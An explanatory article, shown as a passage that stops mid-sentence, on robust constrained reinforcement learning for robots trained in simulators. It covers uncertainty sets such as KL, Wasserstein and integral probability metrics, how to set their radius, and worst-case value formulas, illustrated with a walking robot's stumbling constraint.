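# Robust reinforcement learning under simulator-to-real mismatch: integral probability metrics and surrogate objectives for safety constraints

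## How simulator errors break a safety constraint

Robust constrained reinforcement learning studies how to train a controller in a simulator so that it respects a safety limit in the real system, even though the real system behaves somewhat differently. Reinforcement learning is a family of trial-and-error methods in which a controller acts and receives a numerical cost, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to reduce the total cost. Errors on a physical machine can wreck hardware or hurt people, so engineers prefer to make those errors in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the best simulators only approximate the world, so a controller that kept its safety limit in simulation can break it in the real system.

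### A walking robot as a decision process

A four-legged robot has to cross a warehouse at a commanded speed without stumbling. This task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $s$ (joint angles, body tilt, speed), a set of actions $a$ (motor commands), transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, and a cost for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The controller is a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The simulator's transition probabilities are called the nominal model, $P_0$.

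The robot has two costs, both between 0 and 1. The objective cost $c_0$ grows with the gap between the commanded speed and the actual speed. The constraint cost $c_1$ is 1 on any step in which the robot stumbles and 0 otherwise. For each of them, the discounted cost of a policy under a model $P$ is

$$J_i(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad i=0,1,$$

where the first state comes from an initial distribution $\mu$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks costs that lie further in the future. One can also read discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$ the average run then lasts 100 steps, and this number, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, is the effective horizon. It is also the largest discounted cost possible.

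A constrained MDP adds a threshold $b$, and the goal is to minimise $J_0(\pi,P)$ subject to $J_1(\pi,P)\le b$. Keeping the two objectives separate is useful because nobody has to decide in advance how many stumbles a faster crossing is worth. The constraint limits the expected total, so it doesn't forbid any single stumble.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that in the simulator the robot stumbles with probability 0.010 on every step. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, its discounted constraint cost is $0.010\times 100=1.0$, which is within a threshold of 1.1. The real floor is slightly more slippery, and the probability there is 0.013. The cost rises to 1.3 and the policy breaks the constraint. The horizon has multiplied an error of 0.003 per step, which would be hard to notice in a short trial, into an error of 0.3 in the cost.

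Trained policies are likely to sit near the threshold. If a little more risk makes the crossing faster, an optimiser will take that risk until the simulated cost reaches $b$, which leaves no margin if the simulator underestimates the real cost.

And this was the mild case, in which the robot recovers from each stumble. Suppose instead that it falls and stays down, at a cost of 1 on every later step, and that the simulator leaves this possibility out altogether. With the same real probability of 0.003 per step, the simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is about 22.9. (The number follows from $V=\gamma\,(0.997\,V+0.003\times 100)$, where $V$ is the cost from an upright start.)

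No error of that size can do more damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, used essentially this two-state construction, stated for rewards, to show that their bound is exact. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. The simulation lemma, a standard result that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's discounted cost by $\gamma\delta H^2$. For $\delta=0.003$ that is 29.7. For $\delta=0.02$ it is 198, which is useless, since no discounted cost can exceed 100. The older proof goes wrong by misplacing a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr follow the overlap between the simulated and real state distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives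 each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains, and the bound becomes

$$|J(\pi,P)-J(\pi,P_0)|\;\le\; H-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

This gives 22.9 for $\delta=0.003$ and 66.4 for $\delta=0.02$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the analysis cannot be tightened, improvement has to come from changing what the training optimises.

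### Where the errors come from

Some simulator errors are wrong parameter values. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure, and a robot that learned with the wrong values typically overshoots or undershoots, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025). For walking robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends carefully identifying each link's mass, centre of mass and inertia as often the most effective first step.

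Other errors come from physics that the simulator leaves out. Most simulators model a motor as delivering the commanded torque instantly, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones, and their electronics add further delays. The errors are worse for contact, because simulators use point contacts and simplified friction to save computing time. Real materials deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off in quick succession. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates such dynamic gaps from kinematic ones, such as a wrong joint limit or a badly calibrated coordinate frame. Accurate modelling can often reduce kinematic gaps, but dynamic gaps are harder to remove because current physics engines capture the dynamics only partly.

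A third group changes while the robot is in service. Floors get wet and wear smooth. Aljalbout and colleagues add that gears wear and loosen, temperature alters motors and sensors, and a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, which lowers the torque the joints can reach. An engineer can weigh the robot once and correct its mass in the simulator, but friction measured on a dry floor is wrong once the floor is wet, so no single model of this group stays correct.

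Training makes simulator errors more harmful than random errors would be. It searches for policies that score well in the simulator, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that some policies do so only by exploiting modelling inaccuracies. If the simulator underestimates slip for one odd gait, the search tends to favour that gait. The same survey distinguishes the reality gap (how far the simulated and real dynamics differ) from the performance gap (how far one policy's results differ between them). Nobody can close the reality gap completely, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer, and the three main responses all aim at such a policy.

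### Three responses

Domain randomisation trains one policy over many simulator settings. At the start of each run, the algorithm draws settings such as friction, mass and delay from chosen ranges, and the policy has to do well on average over the draws. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) credits the idea to Josh Tobin and colleagues. The method fits existing training software, runs in parallel, and has been used for some of the best-known results in robotics. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that, with a well-chosen sampling distribution, it improves with more data at the best possible asymptotic rate. The paper conjectures that robust control lags behind because it is conservative. However, domain randomisation enforces the constraint only on average. If our robot's constraint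 cost is 0.8 on half the simulated floors and 1.3 on the other, slippery half, the average is 1.05, so the policy passes the threshold of 1.1 even though it breaks the constraint on every slippery floor.

Apart from the problem with averaging, domain randomisation can fail when all the simulators err in the same direction. As and colleagues constructed an example in which every simulator lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of reality and domain randomisation still returns an unsafe policy. From the start state, two actions can lead to a state that earns the task reward and incurs the constraint cost at every step from then on. In every simulator, the first action reaches that state with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the second with probability $1/2$. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. The threshold is set at exactly the simulated cost of the first action,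 so training picks that action, and its real cost exceeds the threshold. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the threshold is 54.45 and the real cost is 59.4. The second action would have been safe. Reweighting the simulators doesn't help, because every one of them underestimates the cost. Using the worst simulator instead of the average wouldn't help here either, because the real dynamics are not among the simulators. In the same work, policies trained with domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it on two real robots.

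Adversarial training replaces the random draws with an opponent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a modelling error acts like an extra force on the system. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, acts like a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. They trained a second policy to apply destabilising forces to the simulated robot, for example at its feet, and alternated between improving the controller against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed controller. On four simulated locomotion tasks, with 50 training runs each, the controllers earned higher average reward than a standard baseline even when nothing disturbed them at test time. The method is meant to make controllers resist disturbances found by active search, which random sampling might miss. But the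 result depends on the opponent, and Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough opponent can always prevent the controller from completing the task.

Later work has tried to restrain the opponent without a hand-tuned penalty. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains the opponent on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared force, so a bigger push raises this ratio only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. On a simulated double pendulum, this gave the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force level and in 8 of 9 settings of the masses; on an easier single pendulum, the advantage was smaller. Lee and Lee note that this is not a formal robustness guarantee, since the ratio describes one trained pair of policies and not the worst possible disturbance. Neither of these two methods includes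 a separate safety threshold.

In worst-case optimisation, the designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of transition models around the nominal model $P_0$, and looks for the policy whose cost is lowest under the worst model in the set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to Garud Iyengar and to Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui in the mid-2000s. If the worst case is computed correctly and the real dynamics lie in the set, the real cost cannot exceed the worst-case cost. Neither of the other two responses offers this guarantee. The guarantee does not cover dynamics outside the set, however, and the search for the worst model takes extra computation. A policy that prepares for the worst also performs somewhat worse under ordinary conditions.

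### The robust constrained problem

A worst-case method that looks only at the objective still leaves the safety limit unprotected. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, therefore proposed to merge the robust and the constrained MDP. In the cost form that Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also use, the robust constrained MDP with one constraint is

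$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_1(\pi,P)\le b.$$

The problem is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case objective cost among those whose constraint cost stays at or below the threshold $b$ under every model in the set. Each inner maximum is called a robust value. A policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. The violation of an infeasible policy is the amount by which its worst-case constraint cost exceeds $b$.

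The formula contains two maximisations, and they can have different answers. Suppose that the set for our robot holds three models and that some policy has these costs (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Objective cost $J_0$ | Constraint cost $J_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 | 1.0 |
| Heavy load | 30 | 0.9 |
| Slippery floor | 22 | 1.3 |

The heavy load slows the robot down, which worsens the objective but reduces stumbling. The slippery floor hardly affects the robot's speed but makes it stumble more. An algorithm that finds the worst model for the objective and then checks the constraint under that same model will select the heavy load, compute a constraint cost of 0.9 and classify the policy as safe. The policy is in fact infeasible, because it violates the constraint by 0.2 on the slippery floor. Searching for the model with the largest sum of the two costs fails in the same way,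 since the load has the larger sum (30.9 against 23.3).

The separate maxima are pessimistic as a pair, since the robot faces either a slippery floor or a heavy load, and no model in the table produces 30 and 1.3 together. Russel and colleagues note that in reality both costs arise along the same trajectory. They suggest picking one of the two worst models, according to whether the designer cares more about the objective or the constraint, and evaluating both costs under it. This makes the algorithm simpler but gives up one of the two guarantees, and with the heavy load as the common model, it would be the safety guarantee. Each separate maximum is still a correct limit on its own cost, which seems the right thing to require for a safety constraint.

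Sun and colleagues stress that the worst transition model also changes whenever the policy does, and differs between the reward and the constraint, so an update that was safe under the previous worst model need not be safe under the new one. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the standard dynamic-programming methods for robust MDPs therefore don't apply to a weighted combination of the two costs, because there is no single worst model. This is one reason Lagrange multipliers, the usual tool for constrained problems, run into difficulty here.

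Whether the problem has a solution depends on the set, which must be large enough to include the real dynamics but not so large that it rules out every useful policy. For example, if the set contains a floor so slippery that every policy stumbles with a probability of at least 0.012 per step, then every policy has a worst-case constraint cost of at least 1.2, and none is feasible at a threshold of 1.1. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier adversarial work on similar grounds, for assuming that somebody has already tuned the set so that preparing for its worst member is also the best preparation for the real system.

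## Choosing which dynamics to guard against

An uncertainty set needs a way to measure the distance between two models and a limit on that distance. Before choosing either, the designer has to decide whether an error in one state restricts the possible errors in the others.

### Rectangularity

Robust methods usually assume that the simulator's error for one state and action does not depend on its error for any other. A set of transition models is (s,a)-rectangular if it has a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of next-state distributions for every state and action, and contains every combination of their members. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, which lets errors depend on each other across actions in the same state, but not across states.

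The assumption makes dynamic programming possible. For a policy $\pi$ and a cost $c_i$, the robust Bellman operator turns a guess $V$ of the worst-case cost from each state into a better guess:

$$(T_i^{\pi}V)(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[c_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\Big].$$

The maximum involves only one state and one action. The set contains every combination of local distributions, so the locally worst ones together form a model in the set, and that model is the worst from every starting state. Each update multiplies the largest error in $V$ by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a first guess of zero, wrong by at most 100, the error falls below 0.01 after 917 updates. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, introduced this robust value iteration in 2005. The constrained problem needs one such calculation for each cost, because the two costs can have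 different worst models.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) add a statistical reason for the assumption in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*. If an engineer estimates the transition probabilities from a separate set of samples for each state and action, the estimation errors do separate in this way.

### What becomes hard without it

Simulator errors are often linked across states, since a slippery floor, for example, affects every state. Even a short list of simulators is usually non-rectangular. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a set of two models is non-rectangular if they differ at more than one state. Evaluating a policy on such a list is still easy, by solving one linear system per model and taking the worst result, but finding the best policy is harder.

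One difficulty is that the best policy may need memory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example, restated here with costs instead of rewards. On every second step, a controller chooses between two actions. In one model, the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad state, which costs 1. In the other model, the outcomes are swapped. A policy that uses only the current state can do no better than toss a coin every time, and with $\gamma=0.99$ its worst-case cost is 24.9. A policy with memory tosses a coin once and uses the resulting state to choose correctly from then on, which lowers the cost to 0.495. Any (s,a)-rectangular set that contains both models also contains one in which both actions lead to the bad state, and every policy costs 49.7 in that model.

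For general sets with infinitely many linked models, even evaluating one policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, considers a policy that earns a reward on each visit to a home state. The set links the states by requiring the probabilities of entering each state, like those of leaving it, to add up to 1. The worst model delays each return to the home state as long as the allowed transitions permit, and the delay reaches its maximum only if those transitions contain a round trip that visits every state exactly once. Deciding whether such a round trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

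Rectangularity makes the problem much easier to solve, and results from 2026 show fairly precisely how much. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) studied sets defined by linear inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, they evaluate a deterministic policy in polynomial time and find an optimal one in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. For s-rectangular sets, they prove only that polynomial memory suffices, a weaker upper bound. For sets that limit the error in each probability, Asadi and colleagues bounded the number of arithmetic steps independently of the input's numerical precision. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations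 and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, obtained such bounds for several further sets, including Wasserstein sets. Both results again assume a fixed discount factor. These exact results don't cover sets with curved boundaries, such as KL balls, for which value iteration gives approximate answers.

The discussion so far concerns a single cost. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has any feasible policy is NP-hard, even with (s,a)-rectangular dynamics. The proof encodes a logical formula with a separate cost function for each clause, so it does not cover problems with a single constraint. Rectangularity therefore lets an engineer efficiently check whether a given policy is feasible, but finding a feasible policy can still be hard.

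### What it costs

The price of rectangularity is that the set contains models that cannot occur. Suppose that our robot's route has straight stretches and turns, that the floor is the same everywhere but of unknown grip, and that some policy has these discounted stumbling costs (invented again):

| Floor | On the straights | In the turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
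| Rough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Worst of each | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

At a threshold of 1.1, the policy is safe on either floor. The rectangular set also contains a floor that is slippery on the straights and rough in the turns, so the algorithm computes a worst case of 1.6 and rejects the policy. The error is conservative, but the robot may have to walk more slowly than necessary.

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object more generally that the environment is usually not an opponent. The wind around a drone, for instance, does not depend on the drone's policy. They also show that optimizing only for the worst case can fail to rule out poor policies. In their example, one action reaches the only rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, for $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5. At $\xi=0$ both earn nothing,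 so every policy is optimal in the worst case, although the second action is better at every other value. They therefore choose a policy with the best worst case for which no alternative does at least as well under all the dynamics considered and better under some. This adds little computation and keeps the worst-case guarantee.

Another way to reduce conservatism is to minimise regret, the gap between a policy's value and the best value achievable under the same model. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard even when the set is (s,a)-rectangular. For robust constrained problems, (s,a)-rectangular sets with the ordinary worst case remain the practical default, and the designer can limit conservatism mainly by choosing the distance and the radius.

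### Six ways to draw the set

Let $p_0$ be the nominal next-state distribution for one state and action, and $q$ a candidate for the real one. Suppose the robot will next be upright, stumbling or fallen. The simulator doesn't model falls, and gives these states probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0. The constraint costs from these states onwards are 1, 2 and 100, so the nominal expectation is 1.01. The table shows how far six common sets, each with a radius of 0.01, raise this expectation. Two need a scale, so let the tilt $\psi$ be 0 for upright, 1 for stumbling and 3 for fallen.

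| Set | Which $q$ it contains | Worst expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | $q=(1-\rho)p_0+\rho r$, for any distribution $r$ | 2.00 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert q(s')-p_0(s')\rvert\le\rho$ | 2.00 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_{s'}q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p_0(s')}\le\rho$ | 1.03 |
| Chi-squared | $\sum_{s'}\frac{(q(s')-p_0(s'))^2}{p_0(s')}\le\rho$ | 1.02 |
| Wasserstein-1 | moving $p_0$ onto $q$ costs at most $\rho$ (probability × change in tilt) | 1.50 |
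| IPM on the mean tilt | $\lvert\mathbb{E}_q\psi-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\psi\rvert\le\rho$ | 1.66 |

The table shows which model errors each set guards against, but it does not rank the sets by caution, because the same radius means something different in each row. Under contamination, the next state follows the simulator with probability $1-\rho$ and can be anything otherwise. For total variation, the worst model moves a probability of 0.01 from the lowest-cost next state to the highest-cost one, however far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance weights the probability moved by how far it moves, and the worst model in that set turns half of the stumbles into falls, which moves a probability of 0.005 by a distance of 2. The worst models in the KL and chi-squared sets can only make stumbles more frequent, because both distances depend on probability ratios and the simulator gives falls zero probability.

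All six require little enough computation to use inside value iteration. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists contamination, IPM and p-norm sets (total variation is half of the 1-norm) as sets whose robust values an algorithm can compute efficiently.

### Integral probability metrics

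An integral probability metric (IPM) compares two distributions through the expectations of a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\big(\mathbb{E}_p f-\mathbb{E}_q f\big).$$

The choice of $\mathcal{F}$ determines which errors the IPM measures. If $\mathcal{F}$ consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, the best test function is 1 wherever $p$ exceeds $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and the IPM is the total variation distance. If $\mathcal{F}$ consists of the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at any two states differ by no more than the distance between those states, the IPM is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

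Maximum mean discrepancy starts from a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures how similar two states are. The kernel defines a normed space of functions built from weighted sums of similarities, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains those with norm at most 1. The squared distance is $\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$, with $X,X'$ drawn independently from $p$ and $Y,Y'$ from $q$, so samples are enough to estimate it.

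Ganguly and colleagues use a class designed for large state spaces. A feature vector $\psi(s)$ describes each state, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions $\psi(s)^\top\zeta$ with $\|\zeta\|_2\le 1$. The distance is then the length of the difference between the mean feature vectors, $\|\mathbb{E}_p\psi-\mathbb{E}_q\psi\|_2$, which is also the maximum mean discrepancy for the kernel $k(x,y)=\psi(x)^\top\psi(y)$. This class is attractive because, for a value function linear in the features, the worst case adds only a multiple of the size of its weights to the nominal expectation.

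A smaller class of test functions gives a smaller distance and therefore a larger set at the same radius. The last row of the table exceeds the Wasserstein row because multiples of the tilt by numbers between −1 and 1 are only some of the 1-Lipschitz functions. The set defined by the mean tilt therefore contains every model in the Wasserstein set and some others. In its worst model, the robot falls with probability 0.0067 and never merely stumbles. An IPM can also be zero when the model is wrong. If the only feature is the sideways position of the foot, a model in which the foot lands 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right otherwise is at distance zero from a perfect step. The features have to include whatever the constraint cost depends on.

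### The worst case in a KL ball

A KL ball has a worst case that can be written down directly. Maximise $\sum q(s')V(s')$ while keeping the KL divergence from $p_0$ at or below $\rho$, and let $\theta$ be the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(s')$ to zero gives

$$q_\theta(s')=\frac{p_0(s')\,e^{V(s')/\theta}}{\sum_{x}p_0(x)\,e^{V(x)/\theta}},$$

and the worst expectation itself is

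$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_qV=\min_{\theta>0}\Big\{\theta\ln\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{V/\theta}\big]+\theta\rho\Big\}.$$

The worst model is the nominal model with more probability on high-cost next states. $\theta$ acts as a temperature. When it is high, the weights are nearly equal and $q_\theta$ stays close to $p_0$. As it falls, the probability concentrates on the highest-cost states that the simulator can reach, and the divergence from $p_0$ grows. One temperature therefore makes the divergence equal $\rho$, and an algorithm finds it by bisection. The exception is when the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the distribution with all its weight on the highest-cost reachable states. The worst expectation is then the largest reachable value. In the example, this happens at $\rho=\ln 100\approx 4.6$.

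With $\rho=0.01$ the temperature is about 0.99. Relative to the simulator, a stumble then gets 2.75 times the weight of an upright state, so its probability rises from 0.010 to 0.027. The formula uses only expectations under $p_0$, so it can be estimated from simulator samples alone, which is why Ganguly and colleagues chose the KL set for their policy evaluator.

### When the simulator rules out what really happens

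The formula also gives the fallen state a weight of about $10^{44}$, but the state's nominal probability is zero, so its reweighted probability is also zero at any radius. KL and chi-squared balls contain only models whose possible next states are already possible in the simulator.

This support problem is worst for a deterministic simulator, which returns exactly one next state for each state and action. Many physics simulators work this way. Any model that gives another next state a positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the simulator, so the ball contains only the simulator at any finite radius. The robust policy is then the ordinary simulator-trained policy, and the computed worst-case cost equals the nominal cost.

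Total variation and contamination sets allow new next states however far they are from the simulated ones. Suppose that a foot lands at one exact point in the simulator but always lands 2 cm further on in reality. The two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, as it would be for a displacement of 1 mm or 1 m. A total variation ball large enough to include the real model therefore includes every model. The Wasserstein distance is 2 cm, as is the IPM distance with position as the feature. Under either distance, a radius of 2 cm includes the real model and excludes one that always displaces the foot by 3 cm. It still includes some implausible models, such as one that displaces the foot by 2 m with a probability of 1%, because the average displacement is also 2 cm.

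Adding random noise to the simulator makes the KL divergence finite, but the radius the KL ball needs then depends on the noise that the engineer added as much as on the simulator's error. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, the divergence is $m^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The 2 cm displacement therefore needs a radius of 2 when $\sigma$ is 1 cm and a radius of 8 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 cm.

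Some theoretical results rule out the problem by assumption. For example, the convergence proof of Ganguly and colleagues requires the ratio between real and nominal probabilities to be bounded. For a simulator with little randomness, a Wasserstein or IPM set seems the better choice. A KL set suits a simulator that already produces every relevant outcome and is wrong mainly about how often each one occurs.

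### Setting the radius

The most direct evidence about the radius is a batch of real transitions. Take one feature with values between −1 and 1, so that its range is $w=2$, and suppose that an engineer puts the robot in the same state 200 times, applies the same action and records the feature of the next state. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, states that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the average of $n$ independent measurements lies within

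$$t=w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $n=200$ this is $2\sqrt{3.69/400}\approx 0.19$. If the simulator predicts a mean of 0.30 and the real average is 0.42, the observed gap is 0.12 and the radius should be $0.12+0.19=0.31$. Adding the two is necessary because the true gap may be larger than the observed one. The simulator's own sampling error is negligible, since further simulated runs cost almost nothing.

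This is in effect a confidence region. Wiesemann and colleagues already proposed, in the 2010 preprint of their paper, building the uncertainty set from an observation history so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single set with nested sets, one for each confidence level, so the designer doesn't have to choose a single radius.

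The figure of 0.19 is optimistic for a real robot. Successive steps of one walk are not independent, so 200 of them contain less information than 200 separate trials. With ten such features instead of one, a simple bound on the length of the whole error vector is 0.77. Nobody can repeat 200 trials for every state and action either. The practical substitute is to pool the transitions, subtract the simulator's prediction from each and average the differences. But large errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average over many states, and the average gives no guarantee for the worst state, whereas the rectangular set assumes a radius that holds at every state.

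System identification, which fits a simulator's physical parameters to measurements, is another way to set the radius. Suppose it places the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 0.7 with 95% confidence. The engineer runs the simulator at several values in this interval, for many states and actions, and records the largest distance from the nominal next-state distribution. This can give each state its own radius, small where the robot stands and larger where it pushes off. If no such measurements exist, the ranges an engineer would use for domain randomisation can replace the confidence interval. Both methods cover only errors that the simulator's parameters can express, so they miss physics that it leaves out. They also fail if all settings err in the same direction, as in the counterexample that As and colleagues constructed against domain randomisation. A few hundred real transitions are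 still worth collecting, because they can reveal a gap that no parameter setting explains.

With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the worst-case cost is very sensitive to the radius. An extra expected cost of 0.001 per step is enough to raise the total from its nominal value of 1.0 to our threshold of 1.1. The sensitivity is even greater if a total variation set allows a move to the fallen state from every upright state. A radius of 0.01 then raises the worst-case cost to about 50, and the policy stays feasible only for radii up to about 0.00001. The set that Asadi and colleagues analyse includes a list of possible next states for each state and action, so the designer can remove falls from the list wherever the robot stands firmly on four legs. Doing so assumes that the real robot cannot fall in one step from those states, and that assumption needs evidence.

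If the radius is too small, the feature gap on fresh real transitions exceeds $\rho$ by more than sampling error, or the robot's measured constraint cost exceeds the worst case computed for its policy. An inaccurate worst-case calculation can also cause the second sign, so it makes sense to check the transitions first. If the radius is too large, training may find no feasible policy, because the lowest worst-case constraint cost it reaches stays above $b$. It may also find a feasible policy that hardly moves the robot, with real stumbling costs far below the threshold on every floor while the objective cost keeps climbing. Training first with $\rho=0$ and then raising the radius in steps distinguishes an excessive radius from an optimiser failure. If training fails at $\rho=0$, either no policy can meet the threshold even in the simulator or the algorithm is at fault. If it succeeds there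 but fails at a smaller radius than the data require, a better simulator or a distance that excludes more impossible models will help more than further training.

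## Computing a worst-case value with an integral probability metric

Robust value iteration needs the worst next-state distribution for every state and action at every update. With a KL ball, each of these requires a separate search for the temperature, which becomes too slow when there are many states. *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an IPM set that avoids the search. The worst-case expectation over this set is the nominal expectation plus a number that is the same for every state and action.

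### Deriving the formula

Suppose that the value function is linear in the features, $V(s)=\psi(s)^\top w$, and that the first feature is 1 in every state. The first entry of $w$ is then an intercept. Write $\bar w$ for the other entries. The distance is the feature-based IPM from the previous section, the length of the difference between two mean feature vectors. Proposition 1 of Zhou and colleagues, translated from rewards to costs, is

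$$\max_{d_{\mathcal F}(q,p_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_qV=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}V+\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2 .$$

To see why the left side cannot be larger, let $\Delta=\mathbb{E}_q\psi-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\psi$ be the shift in the mean features. The expected value then changes by $\Delta^\top w$. The constant feature has mean 1 under both distributions, so the first entry of $\Delta$ is zero and the intercept drops out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and therefore

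$$\mathbb{E}_qV-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}V=\bar\Delta^\top\bar w\;\le\;\|\bar\Delta\|_2\,\|\bar w\|_2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\bar w\|_2 .$$

Both inequalities become equalities if $\bar\Delta$ has length $\rho$ and points in the same direction as $\bar w$, the direction in which the cost rises fastest. The bound is reached only if some $q$ produces that shift. Zhou and colleagues ensure this by relaxing the problem so that the entries of $q$ may be negative but must still add up to 1. If the features are linearly independent, such a $q$ can produce any shift that leaves the constant feature unchanged, so the formula is exact for the enlarged set.

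For genuine probability distributions, the formula is exact if the shifted mean is a weighted average of the states' feature vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Otherwise it is too high, which is the safe direction for a constraint. It can be too low only if the value function is not linear in the features.

### An example, and where the formula overshoots

Let three states have features 0, 1 and 2 and values 1, 3 and 5, so that $V=1+2\psi$ and $\|\bar w\|=2$. The nominal probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the mean feature is 0.7 and the mean value is 2.4. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst case is $2.4+0.1\times 2=2.6$. Moving a probability of 0.05 from the first state to the third gives the distribution (0.45, 0.3, 0.25), which attains this worst case. The distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) also attains it, because the mean value depends only on the mean feature.

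With $\rho=1.5$, the formula gives 5.4, although no state has a value above 5. This result corresponds to a mean feature of 2.2, which is impossible because the largest feature is 2. The relaxed problem reaches 2.2 by allowing negative "probabilities", as in (−0.25, 0.3, 0.95). The formula is exact up to $\rho=1.3$, where all the probability is on the third state. For larger $\rho$, the true worst case stays at 5.

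Zhou and colleagues argue that the relaxation introduces no error if every next state has positive nominal probability and the radius is small. The first condition is stricter than necessary. A simulator that always returns the second state violates it, but with $\rho=0.1$ the formula still gives the correct value, 3.2, because a real model can move a probability of 0.1 to the third state. If the simulator always returns the third state, nothing worse can happen, but the formula still adds 0.2. A deterministic simulator is therefore not a problem in itself, as it is for a KL ball. The formula overshoots when the simulator already predicts an outcome close to the worst one.

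Exact formulas exist for other sets. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, state them for Wasserstein, total variation, KL and chi-squared sets, with $q$ restricted to genuine distributions. In cost form, their Wasserstein formula is

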